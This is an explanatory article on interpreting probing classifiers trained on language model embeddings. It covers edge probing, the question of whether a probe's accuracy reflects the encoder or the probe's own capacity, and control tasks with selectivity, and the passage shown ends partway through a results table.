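# Why a probe's expressive power is limited: telling what the embeddings contain from what the probe computes

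## What a probe is, and the two explanations of its accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property of a text, such as a word's part of speech or grammatical role, from the internal vectors of a language model. Probing spread through language model research in the second half of the 2010s, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing the inside of a network. The language model stays fixed while the probe trains. If the probe then predicts the property well on new sentences, researchers often conclude that the model's vectors contain it. How well a high score supports that conclusion depends on how much the probe can compute on its own, and researchers disagree about how much it should be able to compute.

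### Embeddings, encoders and probes

A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Older word vectors were fixed, so "blind" had the same vector wherever it occurred. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) examined models in which a token's embedding depends on the sentence around it. The network that produces these embeddings is the encoder. Tenney and colleagues took encoders that other groups had already trained to translate or to predict words, and froze them, so that their weights didn't change during probing. The encoders included ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer, both from 2018. Much of the debate about probes has concerned these two. Each token's embedding had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates.

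To build a probe, a researcher runs annotated sentences through the frozen encoder and pairs the resulting embeddings with the labels people have given for the property. The researcher then chooses a probe family, a set of functions that share a form and differ only in their parameters. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes fitting the parameters on one dataset and evaluating the probe on another. Fitting usually means lowering the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The score is often accuracy, the share of held-out words that the probe labels correctly. Belinkov (2021), in his review *Probing Classifiers*, points out that this score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the encoder and the encoder's own training data, so it doesn't measure the embeddings alone. Many words in the held-out sentences also appear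 in the training sentences, so a probe that has memorised the usual tag of each common word will do well on sentences it has never seen.

The simplest family in common use is the linear probe. Write h for an embedding with d coordinates, and suppose that there are k possible labels. The linear probe computes

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a table of k × d weights and b a list of k constants. Each label receives a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the softmax function turns the k sums into probabilities. An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between. With the constants left out, the version with one hidden layer is

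ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces every negative number with zero. A second hidden layer adds another round of weights and another g. The difference in size is considerable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo embeddings of 1,024 coordinates with a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, which gives a linear probe about 46,000 weights. Their default MLP probe, with 1,000 hidden units, has more than a million.

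Adding a hidden layer also increases a probe's expressive power, which is the range of functions it can learn. Suppose two coordinates a and b are each either 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. No threshold on a weighted sum separates the "yes" cases from the others, because the sums for (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total as the sums for (0,0) and (1,1), so the first two cannot both lie above the threshold while the other two both lie below it. A probe with two hidden units can separate them, since g(a − b) + g(b − a) equals 1 in the "yes" cases and 0 in the others.

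### Three tasks

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a tag such as noun, verb or adjective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the sentences "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", where "blind" is an adjective in the first and a verb in the second. A probe that receives only the embedding of "blind" can tag both correctly only if the encoder made that embedding depend on the surrounding words.

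Dependency edges connect each word to its head, the word on which it depends grammatically. In "greed can blind love", the head of "love" is "blind". Hewitt and Liang's probes had to pick the head out of all the words in the sentence, which requires comparing pairs of embeddings. For this task, the counterpart of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores each candidate head by the product h′ᵀAh, where h is the word's embedding and h′ is the candidate's. In a related task, the probe receives both words and must name the relation between them. For example, "love" is the direct object of "blind" in "greed can blind love" and its nominal subject in "love is blind".

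Semantic role labelling is the task of identifying who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the agent and John is the patient, the one who undergoes the action. A word can keep the same role when its grammatical position changes. The window has the same role in "Mary broke the window", where it is the object, and "the window broke", where it is the subject. Tenney and colleagues put tasks like these into a common format, edge probing, in which the probe receives only the embeddings from the marked words or phrases.

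### Two explanations of a high score

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe on the first contextual layer of ELMo gave 97.2 percent of words the right part-of-speech tag. One explanation is that the encoder has already determined from the context that "blind" is a verb here, and the probe only reads this from the embedding. The other is that the embedding contains information such as the word's identity and some trace of its neighbours, and the probe has learned from nearly 40,000 annotated sentences how to turn this into tags. Hewitt and Liang raise this second possibility when they ask, "has the probe just learned the task?" The accuracy would be the same either way, and the encoder and probe may both contribute.

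Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is "encoded in" the embeddings from one that is only "computable from" them. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls uncertainty about which one a probe has found "the attribution problem" and treats it as a basic limitation of learned probes. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between the two a false dichotomy, arguing that, in terms of information, learning the task and finding the structure in the embeddings are the same thing.

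This problem is worst for expressive probes. Hewitt and Liang observe in passing that if the embeddings are a lossless encoding of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from them, given enough training examples. Lossless means that different sentences always get different embeddings, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its embeddings. If the sentence also determines the correct label, then a function that recovers the sentence and analyses it would map the embeddings to the correct label. A sufficiently expressive probe family contains something close to that function, and training can find it with enough annotated examples. The argument doesn't require the encoder to have learned anything about language.

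Real encoders come close to meeting the condition. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most current text generators, two different prompts produce different embeddings at the last token, under mild assumptions and with probability one. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two identical embeddings. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the embeddings of GPT-2 Small, an early model of this type.

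Because the theorem holds for randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones, losslessness is no evidence of linguistic knowledge. It also doesn't make the input easy to read from the embeddings. The recovery algorithm runs the model itself on candidate tokens until one of them reproduces the observed embedding, a computation far beyond any ordinary probe. Probes that take one word's embedding at a time are further restricted, because in a left-to-right model the embedding of "love" in "love is blind" cannot contain anything about the two words that follow.

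The problem is clearest in the extreme case of an "encoder" that only copies the sentence into a vector. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words and no sentence is longer than 20 words, the vector has 20 slots of 10,000 coordinates each. For each word in the sentence, the encoder writes a 1 in the slot for its position, at the coordinate for that word. Another 20 coordinates mark which word the question is about. The embedding of "blind" in "greed can blind love" then has five 1s, four for the words and one for the position of "blind", and zeros everywhere else.

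Now suppose the probe is a complete parser, a program that can analyse English grammar. It reads the four words off the vector, parses the sentence and returns "verb". If this parser labels 95 percent of words correctly from plain text, it will also score 95 percent from the vector, which is the same text in another notation. On the usual reading of probe scores, this would mean that the copying encoder has learned parts of speech, although it has done no grammatical analysis. With a suitable parser, the same would happen for dependency edges and semantic roles.

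A linear probe on the same vectors would do badly. It scores each tag by adding contributions from the words in the sentence and from the position marker. For two words in the same sentence, the word contributions are identical, so only the position marker can separate them, and the probe cannot use it to look up the word being tagged. This is the basic intuition behind weak probes. But the probe also fails because of how the vector is laid out. If the encoder always copied the word being tagged into the first slot, a linear probe could learn each word's most common tag and its accuracy would rise steeply, even though the encoder would still only be moving words around.

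Some modern interpretability methods resemble the parser on a copied sentence. They feed the embeddings of one language model to a second, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them in ordinary prose. The verbaliser is an extremely expressive probe with its own knowledge of the world. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions of fact, such as a country's currency, and compared them with the same kind of model given only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, text alone and the better method both averaged 0.64, and the other method averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.68 for text alone, 0.61 for the better method and 0.27 for the other. A good average on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that the answers came from the embeddings. The results don't prove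 that verbalisers reconstruct the text and answer from their own knowledge, and the better method did beat the Llama baseline on questions about athletes. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the embeddings, and answers based on the rebuilt text scored close to the better method's on most question types.

### Three senses of "encodes"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "encodes". Belinkov notes that papers on probing refer to the quality, readability or usability of embeddings, often without defining these terms. At least three claims need to be kept separate.

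The weakest claim is that a reader with unlimited power could recover the property from the embedding. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) similarly defines encoding as mutual information above some threshold, so knowing the embedding must reduce uncertainty about the property. The definition doesn't mention a probe. An embedding can carry some information about a property without carrying enough to determine it. In one of the paper's examples, the embedding is the square of a number, which preserves the number's size but not its sign, so no reader can recover the sign. From the copying encoder's embedding, however, a reader with unlimited power could fully recover any property that the sentence determines.

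A stronger claim is that the property is *easy to recover*. Ease depends on the readout used, so Su and Zhang define decodability relative to a family of readouts and a tolerated error. The same embeddings can therefore be decodable by MLP probes but not by linear ones, as in the example with coordinates a and b. Other definitions measure ease by how much training data a probe needs or how complex the probe is. The copying encoder does poorly on most of these definitions because it leaves nearly all the analysis to the probe.

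The third claim is that the model *uses* the property, so that its output would change if the property did. Neither of the other claims implies this. Su and Zhang describe an embedding with two independent coordinates, M and Z, and a model whose output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe recovers M perfectly even though the model ignores it. Barez and colleagues mention a realistic version, in which information remains from earlier processing but no later layer uses it. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene and see whether the output changes, which ordinary probing doesn't do.

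Philosophers draw a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from Jacqueline Harding (2023): activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they could in principle misrepresent it. The paper rejects the third criterion, but that criterion does show something odd about the copying encoder. A bare copy of a sentence doesn't mark "blind" as a verb, rightly or wrongly, so it contains no analysis that could be mistaken.

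### The early case for linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) were interested in how easily information can be recovered from a layer. They attached a linear probe to each layer of image classifiers to predict the image's class, and compared the probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without disturbing the model. Processing can't add information about the input, so deeper layers contain at most as much as earlier ones. Yet linear probes became more accurate with depth. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, their error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer probed. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of its raw data. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the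 photograph. They also preferred linear probes because fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum. A hidden layer removes that guarantee, so they considered multi-layer probes "premature".

Two features of their work limit how far the thermometer comparison applies to language. First, their probes predicted the same classes that the network was trained to predict, and that training pushes the final layer towards linear separability. A model that learns to predict words isn't trained to separate parts of speech in this way. Second, in a small digit recogniser with random weights, their probes' error still fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers, so even a linear probe can become more accurate from layer to layer without any training of the network. Hewitt and Liang instead compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill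 as well as their materials. Supporters of MLP probes had a different objection, that a useful property may be present in a nonlinear form that a linear probe will miss.

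## The case for a deliberately weak probe: edge probing

Tenney and colleagues designed their 2019 edge probe "to have limited expressive power on its own", because they wanted to study what information a classifier can extract from the embeddings. They gave the probe embeddings only from inside the marked words or phrases, and they kept the classifier that reads those embeddings shallow. The probe still has hidden layers, so it is too strong by Alain and Bengio's standard.

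### How the probe works

The paper's example is semantic role labelling for the verb "eat" and its argument "strawberry ice cream". For the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream", the encoder turns the five words into embeddings e₀ to e₄. One span contains only e₁, for "eat", and the other contains e₂, e₃ and e₄. The probe should give the label A1, which marks the thing acted on. It never receives e₀, the embedding of "I", and if the sentence continued with "in the park", it wouldn't receive those words' embeddings either.

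The probe first projects each embedding in a span down to 256 coordinates:

pᵢ = Aₖeᵢ + bₖ

The index k is 1 for the verb's span and 2 for the argument's. Each span has its own table of weights Aₖ, so the probe can extract different information from the verb than from its argument.

It then combines the projected vectors in each span into one. A learned list of weights wₖ gives every token a score, a softmax turns the scores into shares, and the span's vector is the weighted sum:

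zᵢ = wₖ · pᵢ

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

rₖ = Σᵢ aᵢpᵢ

Both sums run over only the tokens in the span. If "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" had scores of 0, 1 and 2, their shares would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the phrase's vector would come mostly from "cream". In a one-word span, the word always has a share of 1, so pooling changes nothing.

Finally the probe joins the two span vectors end to end, passes the resulting 512 numbers through a two-layer MLP, and computes a separate probability for each label ℓ:

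h = MLP([r₁; r₂])

P(label ℓ applies) = σ(Wh + b)ℓ

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The probe uses it to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, so the probabilities don't have to sum to 1 as they would with a softmax. This suits tasks in which several labels can be true at once, and it let Tenney and colleagues analyse each label separately. For tasks about a single word or phrase, such as part-of-speech tagging, they leave out the second span.

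Tenney and colleagues don't give the width of the MLP, so the probe's size can only be estimated. Assuming two hidden layers of 256 units each, a probe for the semantic role task, with ELMo's 1,024-dimensional embeddings and 66 labels, has about 740,000 parameters: 524,800 in the two projections, 512 in the pooling scores, 197,120 in the hidden layers and 16,962 in the output layer. With hidden layers of 512 units, the total is nearly 1.1 million. A linear classifier on the same pair of embeddings would need about 135,000. The "limited" probe is therefore roughly the same size as Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe. It had 599,000 labelled pairs to learn semantic roles from, but only about 1,800 for the smallest task.

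The narrow projection also weakens the probe less than one might expect. When both spans are single words, the projection and the first hidden layer amount to one linear map, and a hidden layer of 256 units could use at most 256 directions in its input even without the projection.

### The argument in steps

"The dog" is the agent in "the dog bit Mary" and the patient in "Mary bit the dog". Suppose a probe has to label this role from two spans, "bit" and "the dog". If the embeddings were fixed word vectors, the probe would receive the same input for both sentences, with no information about the spans' positions or the surrounding words. It would therefore give both sentences the same label and get one wrong, however powerful its classifier was. A probe that labels both correctly must be receiving embeddings that differ between the two sentences.

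Tenney and colleagues don't lay out their reasoning as a formal argument, but the usual reading of a high edge-probing score needs these steps:

1. The correct label depends on something outside the spans, such as other words or the word order.
2. The probe receives only the embeddings inside the spans.
3. So if the probe does better than the words in the spans allow, the embeddings carry information about the rest of the sentence.
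4. The classifier is too simple to work out the label from a bare record of the surrounding words.
5. So the encoder had already done at least part of the analysis.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps and holds for a classifier of any strength. Even a complete parser in place of the MLP would still get all its information about Mary from the embeddings. But step 3 is only about where the information came from, so it also holds for the copying encoder described earlier, which does no analysis.

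The conclusion about analysis therefore rests on step 4, which is much less secure. A small MLP can easily learn some useful rules. If the embedding of "blind" stored the preceding word, a few hidden units could learn that "blind" after "can" is a verb. Tenney and colleagues state that their probe has limited power but don't measure how limited it is. Such a measurement would be useful because, in their own comparison, a version of ELMo whose contextual layers had random weights still beat fixed word vectors.

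### Pooling over the whole sentence

Many earlier probes read a single vector for the entire sentence. Tenney and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to tell whether the information is in the embeddings of the words of interest or the probe infers it from the rest of the sentence. For example, suppose a probe averages fixed word vectors over each of the earlier sentences, "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". One average includes "is" and the other includes "can", so the probe could learn to tell the adjective from the verb even though the embedding of "blind" contains no context. Edge probing prevents this by pooling only the vectors within the span.

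One of their results shows how much a probe can gain from words scattered through the sentence. In relation classification, the probe receives two nouns and must identify how the things they name are related, for example that pressure caused a burst. Fixed vectors for the two nouns gave an F1 score of 55.7, and ELMo's embeddings gave 77.8. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted labels that are right, and recall, the share of right labels that the probe predicts.) When Tenney and colleagues also gave the fixed-vector probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, this closed more than 70 percent of the gap. The presence of "caused" is often enough to identify a causal relation. The same addition helped much less on most other tasks.

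Researchers still average embeddings over a whole text and use a weak classifier to argue that the signal comes from the embeddings. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in a hospital record and trained a linear probe to place the patient's main diagnosis in one of seven categories. They chose a linear map so that they could attribute the signal to the embeddings "rather than to probe capacity". The probe reached 91.8 percent at the last of 62 layers, on a measure that doesn't count two clinically related confusions as errors. It had already reached 88.4 percent at layer 2, so the later layers added little. Masking the words that name a diagnosis left the accuracy unchanged, so the probe didn't depend on them. But it could still have used drug names, test results or any other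 clue in the record, because the average includes every token. That matters little for predicting diagnoses, which was Liu and colleagues' main purpose, but a linear classifier alone can't show where the encoder keeps the information or how much analysis it has done.

### What context added in 2019

To separate the contribution of context from that of word identity, Tenney and colleagues also trained the same probe on each encoder's context-free word vectors, as a lexical baseline. They ran it on a broad set of tasks. In constituent labelling, the probe predicts whether a phrase is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and so on. In coreference, it predicts whether two expressions refer to the same thing. In semantic proto-role labelling, it predicts a set of properties, such as whether a participant was aware of the event, instead of a single role. The Winograd task contains pronouns that grammar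 leaves ambiguous, as in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". The table gives their F1 scores for the two main encoders.

| Task | ELMo, word vectors | ELMo, contextual | BERT-large, word vectors | BERT-large, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
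| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |
| Average, all tasks | 75.4 | 84.4 | 75.2 | 87.3 |

The average also includes a second proto-role dataset. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these encoders captured syntax better than higher-level semantics. Constituents and dependencies gained far more from context than proto-roles did. Semantic roles also gained a lot, but mostly from core roles such as agent and patient, which are closely tied to syntax. With ELMo, core roles gained 19.0 points, while non-core roles such as purpose and cause gained 8.8. The proto-role gain of one point is about as large as the margin of error on each score,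 and the Winograd scores are even noisier.

These results are for encoders from 2018, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Researchers have kept applying the method to syntax, and *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review from 2026, counts 147 studies that used probes. The review also fits a regression to 1,577 accuracy scores from the literature, which associates parts of speech and other word-level properties with higher accuracy and argument structure with lower accuracy.

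A lexical baseline can reach an F1 of 90.4 on part-of-speech tagging by learning each word's usual tag, so ELMo's contextual layers don't deserve credit for that much of the score. The contextual probe scores 6.3 points higher, which removes about two thirds of the baseline's errors. Both probes have the same design, so the gain can't be due to a stronger classifier. However, the contextual probe also receives information about the surrounding words, so its gain combines whatever analysis the encoder has done with whatever the probe itself works out from context that the encoder has only passed along.

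### What the design still gives the probe

The edge probe receives spans that human annotators have already marked. For "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", it doesn't have to find the verb, identify where the phrase begins and ends, or detect that the two belong together. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is only part of the job and that their scores aren't comparable with those of systems that must also find the spans. The lexical baselines receive the same spans, so this help largely cancels out when measuring gains over those baselines, but it still raises the absolute scores.

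The probe also learns which layers to read. For ELMo, and in one of two settings for BERT, it replaces the embedding from a single layer with a weighted sum over all of them:

eᵢ = γ(s₀hᵢ,₀ + s₁hᵢ,₁ + ... + s_L hᵢ,L)

Here hᵢ,ℓ is the vector for token i at layer ℓ, and the probe learns γ and the shares s₀ to s_L separately for each task. Mixing adds only 26 parameters for BERT-large, but the average F1 was 87.3 with it and 84.2 when the probe instead received the top layer joined to the word vectors. The encoder never computes this mixture, so a high score shows that the information is available somewhere in the layers, perhaps in pieces, but not that any single embedding contains it.

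And the classifier is non-linear, so it can learn labels like the one in the earlier example with a and b.

### The same probe across the layers of BERT

If the concern is how much the probe computes, one response is to keep the probe fixed and change only what it reads. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, did this with the edge probe and the layers of BERT. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first could read only the word vectors, the next could also mix in layer 1, and so on up to the top. Each probe has nearly the same number of parameters as the one before it, so an improvement must come from the added layer. They write the improvement at layer ℓ as

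Δ(ℓ) = F1 with layers 0 to ℓ − F1 with layers 0 to ℓ − 1

and average the layer numbers, weighted by these improvements, to estimate where the encoder resolves a property:

expected layer = Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If layers 1, 2 and 3 improved the score by 6, 3 and 1 points and later layers did not improve it, the expected layer would be (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1)/10 = 1.5. A second measure is the average layer number, weighted by the probe's learned shares s.

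On both measures, the tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing system, with part-of-speech information appearing earliest, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. But the measures pointed to different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned shares were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute the early improvements to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples. Word vectors alone predicted 89 percent of the part-of-speech tags correctly.

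They also followed individual sentences through the layers. In a baseball report about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe classifies "toronto" as a place in the early layers. In later layers, after the semantic role probe has identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the entity probe switches to an organisation, the team. The researchers read this as BERT revising an earlier decision in light of later information. The order of the changes fits that reading, but the probes were trained separately, and a change in one after a change in the other doesn't show that BERT used the role to settle the entity type.

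This design answers the objection about capacity better than the probe's small size does. Because the amount of probe computation is fixed, it can't explain why the same kind of classifier does better with layer 10 than without it. The comparison doesn't show whether layer 10 contains the finished label or just the information needed to work it out, in a more convenient form. In the BERT study, Tenney and colleagues call the work exploratory and warn that a pattern may be present even if the probe fails to find it.

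### A flatter version

Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, took the edge probe and removed most of its parts, with the stated aim of reducing its expressive power. They dropped the projection, the attention pooling and the hidden layers. Their probe reads the first piece of each of the two words and maps the pair straight to the labels. In the notation used above, it computes roughly

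ŷ = softmax(W[e₁; e₂] + b)

BERT's tokeniser may split a word such as "pineapples" in two, in which case this probe uses only the first piece. The probe keeps the learned mixing of layers and extends it by learning one set of mixing weights for the verb and another for the argument.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych applied it to a multilingual version of BERT. In English, it labelled 97 percent of parts of speech and 95 percent of dependency relations correctly, close to the F1 scores of 96.7 and 95.1 that the full edge probe had obtained from the base version of English BERT. The datasets, metrics and encoders differ, so this is only a hint that the full probe's hidden layers contributed little to its scores on these tasks.

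Kuznetsov and Gurevych tested semantic roles under three annotation schemes. PropBank uses a few numbered roles, VerbNet about thirty named ones such as Agent and Instrument, and FrameNet a separate set for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase. English accuracy was 96 percent for PropBank, 94 for VerbNet and 92 for FrameNet. In German it fell to 71, 73 and 59 percent, which they attribute to a lack of training data, because they had only 5,500 German arguments compared with 23,900 English ones. A flat probe can still be large, because its capacity depends on how finely the annotators divided up the labels. With 768-dimensional embeddings, it has about 7,700 weights for the five English PropBank roles and about 290,000 for the 189 English FrameNet roles.

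They also used the flat probe to dispute one of the 2019 findings. They trained it to predict each proto-role property as a number, and found errors low enough on some properties to conclude that BERT does encode them. The mean squared error ranged from 0.47, for whether the participant is sentient, to 1.29, for whether it exists as a physical object. They didn't compare these errors with those of a lexical baseline, which weakens the conclusion. Whether a participant is sentient is often clear from the noun alone, and the 2019 study found proto-role scores above 80 without any context.

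*Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) simplifies the pooling and keeps the rest of the edge probe, representing each span by its first token. For "strawberry ice cream", the probe would receive only the embedding of "strawberry", which restricts what it can read even further.

### Low capacity as an argument in 2026

The reasoning behind step 4 remains common. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, write that if a "low-capacity probe" predicts a variable accurately, this is evidence that the variable is encoded in an easily accessible form. They studied a small transformer that reasons in a series of vectors instead of written steps. It receives numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 1 and 49 and must compute

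s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. The model outputs only s₃. Liang and Pan wanted to know whether it forms s₂ on the way. Their probe is linear, has no constants and contains just 50 × 256 = 12,800 weights. Its accuracy for s₂ approached 100 percent throughout the six reasoning vectors, where guessing would give 2 percent.

Here we can check whether a linear probe could have done the arithmetic itself. If a vector merely stored x₁ and x₂ in separate slots, the probe's score for each answer would be one number that depends on x₁ plus another that depends on x₂. The inputs (1, 1) and (49, 49) both give s₂ = 2, while (1, 49) and (49, 1) both give s₂ = 0. As in the example with a and b, no sum of separate contributions gets all four right. About 93 percent of all input pairs fall into groups of four like this one, and the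 probe must make at least one mistake in each group, so its accuracy could never exceed 77 percent. Accuracy near 100 percent therefore means that the model has at least combined the two inputs. That is a much stronger case for step 4 than we have for parts of speech, where a word's usual tag already gives most of the answers. But it doesn't prove that the model multiplies, because a network that mixes its inputs in arbitrary non-linear ways might also let a linear probe recover s₂. Nor does it show that the model uses s₂ wherever the probe finds it. When Liang and Pan replaced the sixth reasoning vector with one from a problem with a different s₂, the answer didn't change.

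Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, try to turn low capacity into a theorem. They probed language models for the answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems before the models had written anything. Their proof assumes that the N training labels are independent coin flips, about which the encoder has no information, and that the probe's trained parameters can hold at most P bits. The predictions can't then carry more than P bits about the labels, and it follows that

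expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) · P/N)

If P is one hundredth of N, the bound is about 56 percent, so much higher accuracy would have to come from the encoder.

The bound is correct but weaker than it appears. It reaches 100 percent once P is about 0.72 times N, or about 14,400 bits for the 20,000 examples in their puzzle datasets. A linear classifier with two outputs on Qwen2.5-7B, the model they mainly studied, has about 7,200 weights, so it nearly reaches that limit at two bits per weight. Their probe also trains special input tokens and adjusts the model's token embeddings, which adds many more parameters. A more basic problem is that the bound assumes coin-flip labels, whereas the answers to a logic puzzle follow from its text. The bound therefore limits how much a probe can memorise, but the worry is that a probe might learn a rule, which can take very few bits.

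*What are They Thinking?* (2026) makes the probe smaller by compressing its input. It uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, to represent them with anywhere from one coordinate to the full number. A linear probe then needs only one weight per coordinate. If accuracy barely changes under heavy compression, the paper concludes that the embeddings hold the feature. This method varies the probe's capacity instead of just declaring it low. Stable accuracy does show that a very small probe is enough, but simple properties of the input, such as which word is present, could also survive compression.

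Some recent work compares probes of equal capacity instead of relying on small ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) freezes a model's transformer layers but retrains its token embeddings along with the output classifier, which gives the probe a great deal of freedom. It then trains the same parts around transformer layers with random weights, and credits pre-training only with the difference. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check. On most of their tasks, probes on a randomly initialised model scored within four points of guessing, as their capacity argument predicts. But on the multiple-choice version of a task built from chains of syllogisms, where guessing gives 25 percent, the random model reached 35, 55 and 57 percent at the three levels of difficulty. The trained model scored between 89 and 100 percent, so its training clearly contributed something.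 Even on the random model, though, a probe that was supposed to be too weak to solve the task more than doubled the guessing rate at two of the three levels.

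## The case for testing the probe itself: control tasks and selectivity

The logic-puzzle results suggest that it is hard to tell from a probe's architecture how much the probe can learn on its own. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang noted that researchers worried about complexity had restricted a probe's input to one or two vectors, but that no one had studied probe complexity systematically. They proposed training the same probe on the same embeddings for a second task that the encoder cannot have learned. If the probe does well on that task too, its score on the real one is weaker evidence about the encoder.

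### A control task built by hand

"Love is blind" and "greed can blind love" contain seven tokens but only five word types, because "love" and "blind" each occur twice. To build a control task for tagging, draw a random tag for each type and keep it fixed. Suppose that "love" draws determiner, "is" draws noun, "blind" draws adverb, "greed" draws verb and "can" also draws noun. The two sentences then have these labels:

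| Sentence | Correct tags | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| love is blind | noun, verb, adjective | determiner, noun, adverb |
| greed can blind love | noun, modal, verb, noun | verb, noun, adverb, determiner |

"Blind" is an adverb both times, although its correct tag changes with the context.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have *structure*, meaning that a token's label depends only on its word type, and *randomness*, meaning that each type's label is drawn independently at random. If C is the table of draws, the control label of the word xᵢ is C(xᵢ). For tagging, they drew the labels in proportion to how often the 45 real tags occur, so that the two tasks have a similar balance of common and rare labels.

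The encoder can't have learned C from ordinary text, so the probe has to identify the word from its embedding and recall that word's label. Because of structure, the memorised labels also apply in new sentences. After training on the two sentences above, a probe could label "love can blind greed" perfectly, but in "justice is blind" it could only guess the label of "justice". The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus the share that are new but guessed correctly. If 95 percent of the tokens are familiar and a tenth of the guesses are correct, the score is 95.5 percent.

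Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe tags words accurately but is bad at memorising arbitrary labels for them. Hewitt and Liang reason that the more a probe can decide without using the linguistic properties of the embeddings, the less its accuracy "necessarily reflects" those properties. A high control score shows that the probe could have learned tags word by word, but not whether it did so on the real task.

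### Random heads for dependency edges

For dependency edges, a label is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length. Hewitt and Liang therefore assign each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: the word attaches to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. For example, if "greed" gets the last-word rule, "blind" gets the first-word rule, and "can" and "love" get the self rule, then in "greed can blind love", "greed" attaches to "love", "blind" attaches to "greed", and the other two words attach to themselves. In the correct parse, "greed", "can" and "love" all attach to "blind". To predict the control labels, the probe has to identify each word, apply the rule it learned for that word, and find the right position among the candidates.

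Selectivity on this task isn't comparable with selectivity on tagging. The control task has less to memorise, because remembering one of three rules takes at most 1.6 bits per word type, while remembering one of 45 tags can take up to 5.5 bits. Memorising an answer for each word type also helps less on the real task, because a word's head changes from sentence to sentence much more than its tag does.

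### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo. Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity. Some selectivity values differ by 0.1 from the difference between the listed accuracies because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With dropout of 0.4 | Settings chosen for selectivity |
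|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
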